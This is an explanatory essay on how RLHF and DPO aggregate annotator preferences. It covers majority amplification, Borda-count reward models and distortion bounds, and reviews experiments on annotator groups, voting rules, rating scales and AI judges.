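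The Bradley–Terry model fits a 60–40 split with a score gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.405. The split can still be recovered at this point, because putting 0.405 back into the formula gives 60%.

As with the two poems, the ideal policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so a smaller drift penalty $\beta$ makes it favor A more strongly. The odds of A against B become

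$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{ref}(A)}{\pi_{ref}(B)}\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

From an even start, $\beta = 1$ gives odds of 1.5 to 1, so the policy writes A 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ the odds are $1.5^{10}$, about 58 to 1, and the policy writes A about 98% of the time. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that RLHF and DPO both amplify majorities in this way. They report that developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1. At the bottom of that range, even a near-tie among annotators becomes a firm rule:

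| Annotators who prefer A | Policy writes A, $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | nearly 100% |

These percentages assume that training reaches the ideal solution and that the reward model has learned the split exactly.

The same arithmetic applies to trivial preferences. Slocum and colleagues point out that if annotators slightly prefer one of two synonyms, the ideal policy uses that word nearly all the time. They connect this to a study of academic writing, which found that words typical of ChatGPT became far more frequent after its release.

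#### Voting before training

Many developers combine the labels before training the reward model, usually by majority vote. This reduces the 100 annotators' labels to a single record, "A beat B", which omits the forty who preferred B. If A always wins a pair, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the score gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. In practice the gap stops growing because training ends or because other pairs pull the scores the other way. Raising $\beta$ makes the policy less decisive in general, but it cannot restore the 60–40 split, because the data no longer distinguishes this pair from one on which everyone agreed.

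Small panels have a milder effect. If 60% of people prefer the shorter reply on every pair of this kind, and five annotators vote on each pair, the shorter reply wins the majority vote on 68% of pairs. This raises the score gap from 0.41 to 0.77. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy writes the shorter reply 99.95% of the time.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined majority voting on posts that annotators had labelled as hateful or merely offensive. The paper suggests that averaging makes models overconfident on inputs where people disagree, and hypothesizes that reward models may have the same problem. Each post had only three annotators, so some of the outvoted labels may have come from people who misread the post.

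#### The influence of the starting model

So far the starting model has been equally likely to write either reply. If it favors one, that bias carries over to the trained model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) shows that this happens even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. If the starting model writes A only 1% of the time and 60% of annotators prefer A, the ideal policy with $\beta = 1$ still writes A 1.5% of the time. The trained model matches the annotators only if $\beta$ is 1 and the starting model is equally likely to write either reply, and the second condition is practically impossible for a language model.

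Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the trained model virtually ignores a minority preference, *preference collapse*. Without a drift penalty, a 51–49 split is enough to cause it, because a policy that only maximizes the score always gives the higher-scoring answer. With a penalty, collapse occurs when the starting model gives one of the answers almost no probability. The trained model then almost never gives that answer, even if most annotators favor it.

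To see how lopsided starting models are, the researchers had two small open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, each write two replies to every prompt. They then calculated how each model split its probability between its own two replies. The split was often close to 0% and 100%, while the reward model's predictions for the same pairs were much more even.

They suspect that length explains much of this. A language model's probability for a text is the product of the probabilities of its words. If each word had a probability of one half, a reply 50 words longer than another would be about a quadrillion times less likely. If so, the result is weaker evidence about opinions than it first seems, because a longer reply can be worded in vastly more ways, and a model may often express the same view while almost never producing that exact text. The experiment shows that the starting model's probabilities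 for two particular texts can outweigh the annotators' preference between them, but testing whether viewpoints vanish would require grouping replies by meaning.

### How strongly people care

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to leave the grant out. This slightly improves the answers for most students but seriously harms the ones who need the money.

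A made-up example shows where the information gets lost. Suppose answer A leaves out the grant and answer B explains it. Compared with B, A gives 60% of students 3 more units of benefit and the other 40% 10 fewer. The average student is 2.2 units worse off with A, since $0.6 \times 3 - 0.4 \times 10 = -2.2$. Suppose each student chooses between the answers with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula, using their own benefits as the scores. The students who gain from A choose it 95% of the time and the others almost never do, so about 57% of the labels favor A. A therefore scores 0.29 higher than B, despite being worse on average. If the policy initially gives both answers equally often, training with $\beta = 0.1$ makes it give A about 95% of the time.

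If the poorer students lost 1,000 units instead of 10, the share of labels favoring A would still be 57%, because they already choose B nearly every time and cannot express a stronger preference through their labels.

When the stakes are small, the labels give the right result. If every benefit is 100 times smaller, so that the majority gains 0.03 and the minority loses 0.1, only 49.5% of labels favor A. People are now close to indifferent, and the chance that they choose A differs from 50% roughly in proportion to how much they gain or lose. The logistic curve is almost straight near zero and flattens further out, so making a large difference in benefit even larger barely changes the labels. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, state the limiting case: when people always choose what benefits them more, comparisons contain no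 information about how much more it benefits them.

When annotators simply choose between two answers, only their inconsistency can, in theory, show how strong their preferences are. That requires inconsistency to come from weak preferences, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, but the annotator who rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 was inconsistent for some other reason. Some interfaces also collect ratings of preference strength, but even if developers kept them, two people with equally strong preferences may choose different ratings, such as "much better" and "slightly better".

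### A reward model as a voting rule

Siththaranjan and colleagues call anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input *hidden context*. The student's income is an example, and so is the identity of the annotator. They prove that a reward model trained in the standard way on such data ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from the theory of voting:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

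$\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers, and $p(a,b)$ is the share of choices that favor $a$ over $b$. An answer's Borda count is its average win rate against all the answers. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs picked uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Real reward models have limited data and must score similar texts similarly, so they can only approximate the rule.

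With two answers, the Borda winner is the one that most labels favor, but with three or more, the order of any two also depends on how each does against the rest. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colors. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 of the 15 head-to-head choices, blue wins 6 and green wins 2, so red has the highest Borda count even though three of the five people like blue best. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the 15 choices puts red's score about 0.3 above blue's. If the policy starts with equal probabilities for the three colors and $\beta = 0.1$, it would say "red" about 95% of the time.

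Red wins only because green, which nobody ranks first, is one of the options. This also gives people a reason to lie. If the three who like blue pretended to prefer green to red, red would drop to 4 wins, green would rise to 5, and blue would win with 6. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators may have the same incentive to misreport. One annotator among thousands could have little effect, but about 20 people supplied most of the labels in the Helpful and Harmless dataset.

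Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda ranking matches the ranking by average benefit when people's departures from the average follow the same random pattern for every answer and are independent between answers. This could be roughly true of poems that differ only in small matters of taste. It isn't true of the Pell Grant example, where the disagreement is about one kind of information that some people need badly. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from choices of this kind, no matter how many choices it has. Their proof assumes that everyone always picks the answer that benefits them more.

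They see a benefit as well as a drawback in the loss of intensity. A rule that gave full weight to extreme preferences would protect the poorer students, but it would also give extra influence to people with extreme views, which they say could be dangerous.

An experiment with the Helpful and Harmless dataset shows hidden context in real labels. Annotators judged helpfulness in one part of the dataset and harmlessness in the other, but a reward model trained on both parts gets no information about which they were judging. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each part and one on the two combined. They then gave the reward models pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into harmful behavior.

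The model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher for 52% of the prompts, the one trained only on harmlessness for 4%, and the combined model for 25%. The combined model was also less accurate at judging helpfulness than the helpfulness model, at 68% against 73%. The researchers tested only the reward models, so the 25% doesn't measure how often a chatbot trained on these scores would give harmful answers.

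### How much benefit a single ranking can cost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses another idea from voting theory to measure how much benefit users can lose. The *distortion* of a training method is the highest average benefit any policy could provide, divided by the average benefit of the method's policy, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half of the average benefit they could have had.

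In their model, each person's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1, and each person chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula with their own benefits. A number $s$ sets how sharply choices follow benefit. With $s = 1$, a person who gets 1 from one answer and 0 from another picks the better one 73% of the time, and with $s = 5$ this rises to 99%. The analysis covers a single prompt, unlimited labels and a policy that can mix answers in any proportion. If each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

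$$D(s) = \frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

which is about 1.08 for $s = 1$, 2.5 for $s = 5$ and 5 for $s = 10$.

The proof uses a population whose labels give no information about which answer is best. With $s = 5$ and many possible answers, one fifth of the people get a benefit of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the rest. The other four fifths get nothing from the special answer and 0.1 from each of the others. The special answer's average benefit is therefore 0.20, against 0.08 for any other answer. But it wins only about half of its comparisons, because the minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out in the labels. All the other answers also win half of theirs, so no method can identify the special one from the labels.

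Every method faces this limit, and Gölz and colleagues find that standard RLHF can do worse. Without a limit on drift, its distortion is at most $D(s)^2$, or about 6.4 for $s = 5$. When $s$ is large, it is at least about twice the unavoidable $D(s)$. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in head-to-head comparisons, has a distortion of exactly $D(s)$.

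When the policy must also stay close to its starting model, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with $s$. This can happen with just three answers if the pairs to compare are chosen badly. Suppose nearly everybody loves answer C, and almost all comparisons are between C and one of the other two. The majority gets a benefit of 0.2 from A and none from B, while 2.5% of people get a benefit of 1 from B and none from A or C. With $s = 5$, A and B both lose to C about 97% of the time, but B loses slightly less often because its few supporters choose it reliably. The reward model therefore scores B above A. If the starting model almost never writes C, and the policy must stay too close to it to start writing C, the policy can only shift between A and B, and it moves to B. The average user then gets a benefit of 0.025, instead of the 0.195 that A would give.

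This example works only if annotators compare answers that the model will hardly ever give. Usually, the starting model writes the answers that annotators compare, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can get in that case. The exponential result is therefore more a warning about training on comparisons of other models' answers, a common practice with public datasets, than about RLHF in general.

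Distortion describes the worst possible population, so it doesn't predict the loss in an ordinary one. Brodkey and colleagues ran a small test using people's real ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person from some of the ratings and used others to measure how much people would like the coffee they were served. Nash learning, which serves everyone from the same mix of coffees, had an average distortion of 1.28 for the group that fared worst, meaning that group got about 78% of the benefit its own best fixed mix would have given it. A method given each person's group memberships reduced the distortion to 1.08. The comparisons were simulated, and a prompt has far more than four possible answers, but the test shows that a group can lose a noticeable amount even under the method with the best worst-case guarantee.

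### Reward models on contested pairs

In principle, a reward model that gives each answer a single score can represent disagreement over a pair of answers by scoring them nearly equally. Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models do this on the pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 where annotators' preferences diverged.

The researchers trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open language model, using either the majority's choice on each pair of answers or every annotator's label separately. They then took 500 new pairs from each dataset and recorded the Bradley–Terry probability that the reward model assigned to the answer it scored higher, where 0.5 is a tie.

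On MultiPref, the model trained on majority choices was about as decisive on diverging pairs (averaging 0.798) as on pairs where no annotator had rejected the majority's choice (0.786). It was less decisive (0.66) when most annotators had declared a tie. The model had therefore learned something about when people are indifferent, but it treated disagreement among annotators like agreement.

Training on every label, including the dissenting ones, made the model more cautious everywhere, but the difference between its averages was still negligible, at 0.66 on diverging pairs and 0.67 on agreed ones. Majority voting therefore can't be the whole explanation. A reward model has to predict from the text alone how people will choose on a pair it has never seen, and this training apparently taught it which features people tend to favor but not which ones they disagree about.

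Some decisiveness on diverging pairs is justified, because a 3–1 split among annotators counts as diverging and fits a probability of 0.75. But the agreed pairs should then have received probabilities well above 0.8, which they did not.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a small score gap at least signals that a pair is contested. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen uncontested one, so 0.5 is chance. For this test, they counted a pair as contested only if some annotators significantly preferred one answer and some significantly preferred the other.

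| Reward model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority choices | 0.458 | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.438 | 0.489 |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 0.494 | not tested |
| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 0.400 | not tested |

None of them beat chance. If the MultiPref test set had the same share of contested pairs as the full dataset, it contained only about 55 contested pairs, so the difference between 0.458 and 0.5 could easily be luck. Nemotron's 0.400 is harder to explain by luck and suggests that its gaps were, if anything, larger on contested pairs. The two larger models were among the best available at the time of the test, so size alone was not enough to identify contested pairs. Reward models that predict a spread of scores were better at identifying them.

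Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, found a related weakness with a different method. They took 150 pairs of answers from six datasets and asked three annotators to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each answer. The scores of a widely used small reward model had a correlation of 0.80 with these estimates for the 44 prompts with a single correct answer, but only 0.57 for the 106 prompts with several acceptable answers. Part of the difference arises because more of the second group came from datasets the model was not trained on. For datasets it was trained on, the correlations were 0.84 and 0.69. The annotators were also guessing what others would prefer, and all three may have made the same wrong guess.

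#### Judges that rarely call a tie

Developers often compare finished models by asking another language model to judge their answers. If the judge picks a clear winner on a contested pair, a model loses points for an answer that many people prefer. Zhang and colleagues gave a judge the instructions from Arena-Hard, a popular automatic test of chatbots, and counted how often it named a winner:

| Human labels | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
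|---|---|---|
| Agreed on the better answer | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly agreed on a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverged, with significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge named a winner about as often on the pairs that divided annotators most as on the pairs they agreed on. On HelpSteer2, it did so somewhat less often across all diverging pairs.

Among diverging pairs in MultiPref where one answer complied and the other refused, the judge also favored compliance 68% of the time and refusal 18%, and called the rest ties. When both answers refused, it preferred refusals that suggested a solution or professional help to ones that only said the model couldn't comply. For requests with several possible meanings, it gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to answers that covered more than one meaning and 6.94 to answers that asked for clarification.

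These preferences are not errors in themselves, since people had not agreed on an answer either. But a developer may have good reasons to make a model refuse whenever some people consider a request unsafe, or ask for clarification before guessing, and an automatic test would lower the model's score for doing so. Zhang and colleagues used one of their own reward models to pick out the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a test built from real users' requests. Of these, 21 involved a choice between complying and refusing, and WildBench's judge preferred the complying answer in all 21. In six other cases a model had asked for clarification, and it lost five of them. The researchers recommend removing divisive prompts from tests of general ability. That would stop the penalties, but the tests would no longer measure how models handle requests on which people disagree.

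### The case for a single score

Copying the split among annotators is not obviously fairer than following the majority. If all users care equally, following the majority does the most good on the necklace pair. A model that always writes the short reply pleases 60% of users, while a model that writes the short reply 60% of the time and the long one 40% of the time pleases only 52%, since $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$.

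Amplifying the majority also removes mistakes. Suppose 80% of annotators recognize the correct answer to a factual question and 20% miss an error in the other answer. A model that matched this split would repeat the error a fifth of the time, which is undesirable. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model repeats it about once in a million answers. Slocum and colleagues accept this argument and suggest it may explain why the quality of their own models dropped when they moved the outputs closer to the full range of preferences in the Helpful and Harmless dataset. They attribute much of the disagreement in that dataset to random error.

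*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that Borda counting never ranks an answer above one that everybody prefers, although it can go against the majority on a particular pair, as with red and blue. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF does follow pairwise majorities if a single person labels each comparison, which is how developers usually collect labels. But one annotator's choice may differ from what most users would choose.

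The strength of this defense depends on why annotators disagree. Where the disagreement is error, developers should want a firm rule. Repeated labels can separate an annotator's inconsistency from her stable views. According to *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026), the rate at which two different annotators disagree, minus the rate at which one annotator contradicts herself, equals exactly half the variance in labels that comes from lasting differences between people.

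When people disagree out of conviction, it matters whether the same people are outvoted each time. If each user is in the majority on most questions, a model that always follows the majority serves everyone tolerably well. If the same 40% of users are outvoted on every prompt, the model suits only the other 60%. The average can be 60% in both cases, so it doesn't show which one applies.

A model can also give different users different answers. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups that each value only one of two answers. Any fixed policy achieves half of the possible benefit, while a policy conditioned on who is asking achieves all of it. In the necklace case, the user could say that they like short replies.

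## How the choice of annotators and voting rule changes the trained model

The arithmetic of aggregation shows that a trained model can depend heavily on who labels the answers and how developers combine the labels, but finding the size of the effect in practice requires experiments with real people and models. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* by training the same seven language models on different versions of one collection of human ratings. Some versions contained only one social group's ratings, and others combined everyone's ratings using different rules.

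### Ratings from 1,095 people

Ali and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. They had a model without safety filtering answer prompts about gender from public datasets designed to provoke bad answers or expose bias. To vary the answers, they sometimes told the model to reply as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. When one prompt asked why women are such a pain, the model replied that women are a blessing, caring and nurturing, which an annotator could reasonably call kind, stereotyped or both.

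Each annotator rated five answers drawn at random from a pool of 1,761 prompt–answer pairs. They used a five-point scale to mark how strongly they agreed that each answer was toxic, stereotypically biased, emotionally aware, sensitive and helpful. This produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 per dimension, with an average of 3.1 annotators per answer.

Annotators disagreed on 85.3% of answers. This figure counts any difference, even "agree" against "strongly agree", so small inconsistencies alone could produce it. For example, if three annotators shared a view, but each gave the rating that matched it half the time and otherwise rated one point higher or lower equally often, they would disagree on 84% of answers.

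Differences between social groups are better evidence that people judge differently. Ali and colleagues report that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did, but the 18% is a difference in odds. If half of women agree that an answer is toxic, their odds of agreeing are 1 to 1 and men's are 0.82 to 1, so 45% of men agree. The table converts all seven clear differences this way.

| Annotators | Compared with | Judgment | Odds ratio | Share who agree if 50% of the comparison group do |
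|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypically biased | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitive | 1.28 | 56% |
| Black | White | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
| Black | White | Sensitive | 1.58 | 61% |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 37% |

The researchers made 70 such comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one result this strong, so most of the seven results are probably real. Toxicity ratings did not differ clearly by politics or ethnicity, and no ratings differed clearly by country.

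People within a group also disagreed a lot. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.38 both among women and among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the political and ethnic groups. A developer who knows an annotator's gender still can't reliably predict how that person will rate a particular answer.

### Models trained on one group's labels

Ali and colleagues next trained separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black annotators, with the same number of ratings from both groups in each comparison. They trained seven open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters using DPO, treating the better-rated of two answers as preferred. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then scored the toxicity of each trained model's answers from 0 to 1 and judged whether each answer showed emotional awareness.

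Averaged over the seven models, training on women's toxicity ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 3.5 points on a 100-point scale. Training on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness instead of conservatives' raised the share of emotionally aware answers by 4.9 percentage points. Training on White annotators' ratings instead of Black annotators' raised that share by 4.6 percentage points.

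Models trained on different groups' ratings differed only on the dimension used for training. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ detectably in emotional awareness from those trained on men's. However, training on one dimension could still change another. Training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness lowered toxicity by about 0.146 from its level before training.

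DPO uses only the order of the answers, so higher ratings from one group do not directly explain the differences between the models. If Black annotators rated every answer one point higher than White annotators, both groups would put the answers in the same order, apart from ties at the top of the scale, and DPO would train nearly the same model. The models must differ because the groups ranked particular answers differently or happened to rate different answers.

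The second possibility is a real concern because the 138 Black annotators supplied at most 690 ratings on each dimension, spread over 1,761 answers. An equally large random sample of White annotators' ratings would mostly cover different answers. All seven models learned from the same human ratings, so an accident in the sampling could push them all in the same direction. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence about the groups than agreement across seven separate samples of annotators would be.

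#### Does a model fit the group that trained it?

Ali and colleagues did not ask whether women prefer the model trained on women's ratings. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) tested a similar question in content moderation. Their 1,000 annotators read pairs of often toxic comments that differed only in the social group they mentioned, and said whether a moderator should treat both the same way. The researchers had chosen 1,500 pairs on which earlier annotators disagreed.

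They added an older dataset and trained small classifiers (models that only sort texts into categories) on each group's labels. They tested how well each classifier predicted new labels from its own group and from the others. The scores are balanced accuracies, which give both possible answers equal weight, so guessing scores 50%.

| Labels to predict | Trained on the same group | Trained on the other group |
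|---|---|---|
| Women's | 62.0% | 62.7% |
| Men's | 59.8% | 60.7% |
| White annotators' | 66.5% | 58.1% |
| Non-White annotators' | 55.6% | 58.4% |
| Under 38 | 60.5% | 55.0% |
| 38 and over | 59.1% | 62.9% |

In four of the six rows, the other group's labels produced the better classifier, although the differences for women and men are within the margin of error. The datasets also differed in size, and a classifier trained on more labels may perform better regardless of who supplied them. Annotators were also guessing what the average American would say, which could hide differences in their own opinions. Still, the results give developers reason to check whether adding annotators from a group makes a model fit that group better.

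Lerner and colleagues also combined the nine classifiers for gender, race, age and politics in an equally weighted vote. The vote predicted the labels of eight of the nine groups significantly better than a single classifier trained on everyone's labels. Combining models usually improves accuracy anyway, so a fairer comparison would have been with a vote among nine classifiers each trained on everyone's labels.

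### Five ways to combine the same ratings

For the voting rules, Ali and colleagues combined all annotators' toxicity ratings in five ways. The changes below are relative to the models before training, so a more negative number means less toxic answers. The number of ratings follows from the size of the dataset and the overall rate of disagreement.

| Rule | Ratings left for training | Change in toxicity |
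|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings of each answer | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Use one random annotator | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers with full consensus | about 260 | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. They conclude that what developers dismiss as noise in annotators' ratings may be an essential safety signal, and that including more perspectives makes models safer.

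The design cannot support such a strong conclusion, because the rules also change the amount of data. Requiring full consensus discards about 85% of the answers and may discard an even larger share of the training pairs, since DPO needs two answers to make a pair. A fair test would compare the remaining 260 answers with 260 chosen at random. Neither the paper nor its supplement includes such a comparison for any of the rules.

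Averaging, majority voting and using one random annotator all leave one rating per answer, so comparing them is closer to a fair test. The number of ratings cannot explain why averaging did much better than the other two. Preserving dissent doesn't explain it either. Using a random annotator keeps minority ratings in proportion across the dataset, but it did no better than majority voting, which removes many of them.

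Majority voting also suits this dataset badly. There is no majority when two annotators rate an answer and disagree, or when three annotators give three different ratings, such as 1, 3 and 5. Averaging those three ratings gives a sensible 3, but the researchers broke ties at random, so their majority vote was often one random annotator's rating. This probably explains why the two rules scored so similarly.

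The voting rules could rank in the same order even if all the disagreement between annotators were noise. Suppose every answer has a true level of toxicity and each annotator misjudges it slightly. The average of three ratings is then more accurate than any one of them, and training on all three lets the errors partly cancel out. A developer still has good reason to follow Ali and colleagues' advice to keep every rating, but possibly only because the extra ratings reduce measurement error.

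Some of the fall in toxicity may not depend on toxicity ratings. Training on ratings of emotional awareness reduced toxicity as much as training on one random annotator's toxicity ratings. The original answers ranged from empathetic to openly patriarchal, so almost any rating of how pleasant they were would teach a model to avoid the worst ones. The seven models were "uncensored" versions, whose creators had removed or left out safety training. A commercial assistant starts with fewer toxic answers, so changing the voting rule would probably reduce its toxicity less.

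#### Evidence from other tasks

*RA-DPO* (Wang, Raeissi and colleagues, 2026) made the equal-size comparison in another task. It used DPO to teach models to recognize sexist posts, with the majority's label as the preferred answer. Six annotators had labelled each post in the main dataset. GPT-4o had the same F1 score, a measure of accuracy on sexist and non-sexist posts together, when trained on 1,661 posts with unanimous labels as when trained on all 5,536 posts (0.821 out of 1).

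But agreement was not the reason, since posts chosen at random worked about as well as posts chosen mainly for agreement in five equal-size comparisons across three models and two datasets. With only 554 posts, one small model did slightly worse on unanimous posts than on random ones (0.512 against 0.543), and another did about the same on both. Lost data is therefore a likely explanation for much of the weak consensus result in Ali and colleagues' experiment. The comparisons are weaker evidence about dissent, because even the randomly chosen posts carried only the majority's label.

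Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on only the 665 posts that had split the annotators three against three. Its score fell from 0.724 before training to 0.653. These posts have no majority, so whichever label the researchers used was arbitrary.

Other experiments reached different conclusions about whether to combine labels. Lerner and colleagues found that classifiers trained on every label were more accurate than those trained on majority votes. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) found that grouping annotators who tended to agree and predicting each group's labels worked better than either majority voting or modelling each annotator separately.

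Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, trained models to predict how different groups rate the politeness and offensiveness of a text. For politeness, they found the opposite of Lerner and colleagues: models trained on combined labels, even simple majority votes, matched the groups' ratings better than a model trained to predict every annotator individually. For offensiveness, the choice made no significant difference. Predicting individuals requires enough labels from each person, so this is a harder test for uncombined labels than Ali and colleagues' approach of pooling them all.

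These four experiments measured how well a model predicts or reproduces people's labels, while Ali and colleagues measured how toxic a model's own writing became. A voting rule could improve results on one measure but not the other.

### Rating scales and training methods

Ali and colleagues also tested how fine the rating scale needs to be. They merged the five-point toxicity ratings into three points (disagree, neutral, agree) and made a two-point version by dropping the neutral ratings. Training on the five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three points and 0.198 for two. The reduction was 22% larger with the five-point scale than with the two-point scale.

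With DPO, a finer scale can help only by ordering answers that would otherwise tie. If one answer gets "agree" and another "strongly agree", the five-point scale ranks them and the coarser scales do not. The two-point scale also loses every neutral rating. The five-point scale's advantage may therefore be another effect of having more training pairs.

The difference between the five-point and two-point scales is statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.0141. The paper gives almost the same p-value, 0.0140, for the much smaller difference between the five-point and three-point scales but calls it marginal, so one of these figures may be a misprint. Nobody in this experiment saw a two-point scale, and people may answer differently when they do. The result is a reason to collect finer ratings, which developers can merge later, but it does not show how annotators would use each scale.

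In a final experiment, the researchers compared DPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This method has the model write several answers to a prompt and makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. They trained on the toxicity and emotional-awareness ratings together:

| Training | Change in toxicity | Change in emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, toxicity ratings only | −0.243 | +0.068 |
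| DPO, emotional-awareness ratings only | about −0.146 | +0.083 |
| DPO, both | −0.159 | +0.084 |
| GRPO, both | −0.020 | +0.029 |

DPO changed the models far more than GRPO did. However, GRPO has a model write new answers during training, and the researchers calculated the rewards from human ratings that did not cover those answers. The difference may reflect how they adapted the ratings as much as the methods themselves.

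Training on both emotional-awareness and toxicity ratings reduced toxicity less than training on toxicity ratings alone, even though it used more ratings in total. The two kinds of ratings sometimes favor different answers, so training on both produces a compromise between them.

### Is "less toxic" a neutral measure?

All these results depend on GPT-4o-mini's scores. To check them, two human experts assessed 50 answers and agreed with the model 85% of the time on average. With so few answers, the true rate could easily be 10 points higher or lower, and the 85% includes agreement by chance. Random grading errors would mostly cancel out over many answers, but a consistent bias toward one group's preferences could distort the comparison between the groups' models, which differed by only 3.5 to 5 points.

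Evidence from another dataset suggests that AI graders can lean toward one group of annotators by that much. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, used MultiPref, where two crowd workers and two screened experts compared each pair of answers. Three AI judges agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts. The gap was 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points on pairs where a judge gave the same verdict in both answer orders. On all pairs it was 2.2 to 4.3 points, and for two of the judges it was not clearly different from zero.

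Jha also found that the experts and the crowd workers preferred opposite answers on 9.2% of the pairs where each group was unanimous. This is weaker evidence that their tastes differ, because if all four people independently picked the better answer 80% of the time, the two groups would still disagree on 11% of such pairs.

An AI grader's lean may also depend on which model does the grading. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared language models with annotators from different social groups in content moderation. In one test, different models most resembled different groups. A different grader might therefore have changed the gaps that Ali and colleagues measured. Rescoring the same answers with several graders would test this.

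Even a perfectly consistent grader would have to apply someone's idea of toxicity. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to act as a fairness and safety researcher and to count language as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful, threatening or attacking, especially toward cultural, racial or gender groups. Men and women differed on this kind of judgment, so if a model trained on men's ratings scores as more toxic, it may be worse by everyone's standards, or it may be closer to what men consider acceptable. Most people would probably accept the grader's scores for threats and open abuse, but the answer that called women a blessing is harder to judge.

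The prompts were also all about gender. Men and women have more reason to disagree about gender than about a recipe or a spreadsheet, so the 3.5-point gap may not carry over to ordinary requests.

A better test would have members of each group judge the models' answers. *ComPO* (2024) trained a model on the preferences of different Reddit communities and recruited judges to match each one, such as women who used Reddit for the AskWomen forum. Judges for a conservative forum preferred the community-trained model's answers 50.6% of the time and an ordinary DPO model's answers 27.6% of the time. Ali and colleagues could run a similar test by having men and women rate answers from both of their models without knowing which was which. If each group preferred the model trained on its own ratings, a single toxicity score would favor one group's preferences over the other's. If both preferred the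 model trained on women's ratings, calling that model less toxic would be much easier to defend.

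## Unequal scores for dialects, opinions and social groups

A reward model with high pairwise accuracy can still predict some people's preferences poorly. Suppose it agrees with nine tenths of users on 80% of their pairs and with the remaining tenth on only 60%. Its overall accuracy is 78%, the same as if it agreed with every user on 78% of pairs, so a developer who checks only the average will miss the difference between the two groups.

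Ali and colleagues varied the labels and measured the resulting models. Most studies of group bias in reward models instead take reward models that others have published and compare their scores across dialects, opinions or social groups. This can reveal a gap but not its cause, which might be the labels, the prompts that annotators saw, or the base model (the language model that developers converted into the reward model).

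### Three measures

The most direct measure is how often a reward model agrees with each group. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, turn people's ratings into pairs and calculate $\alpha(s)$, the share of pairs on which the reward model favors the same answer as the person from group $s$. The disparity is the largest difference between any two groups:

$$\Delta = \max_{s,\,t}\,|\alpha(s) - \alpha(t)|$$

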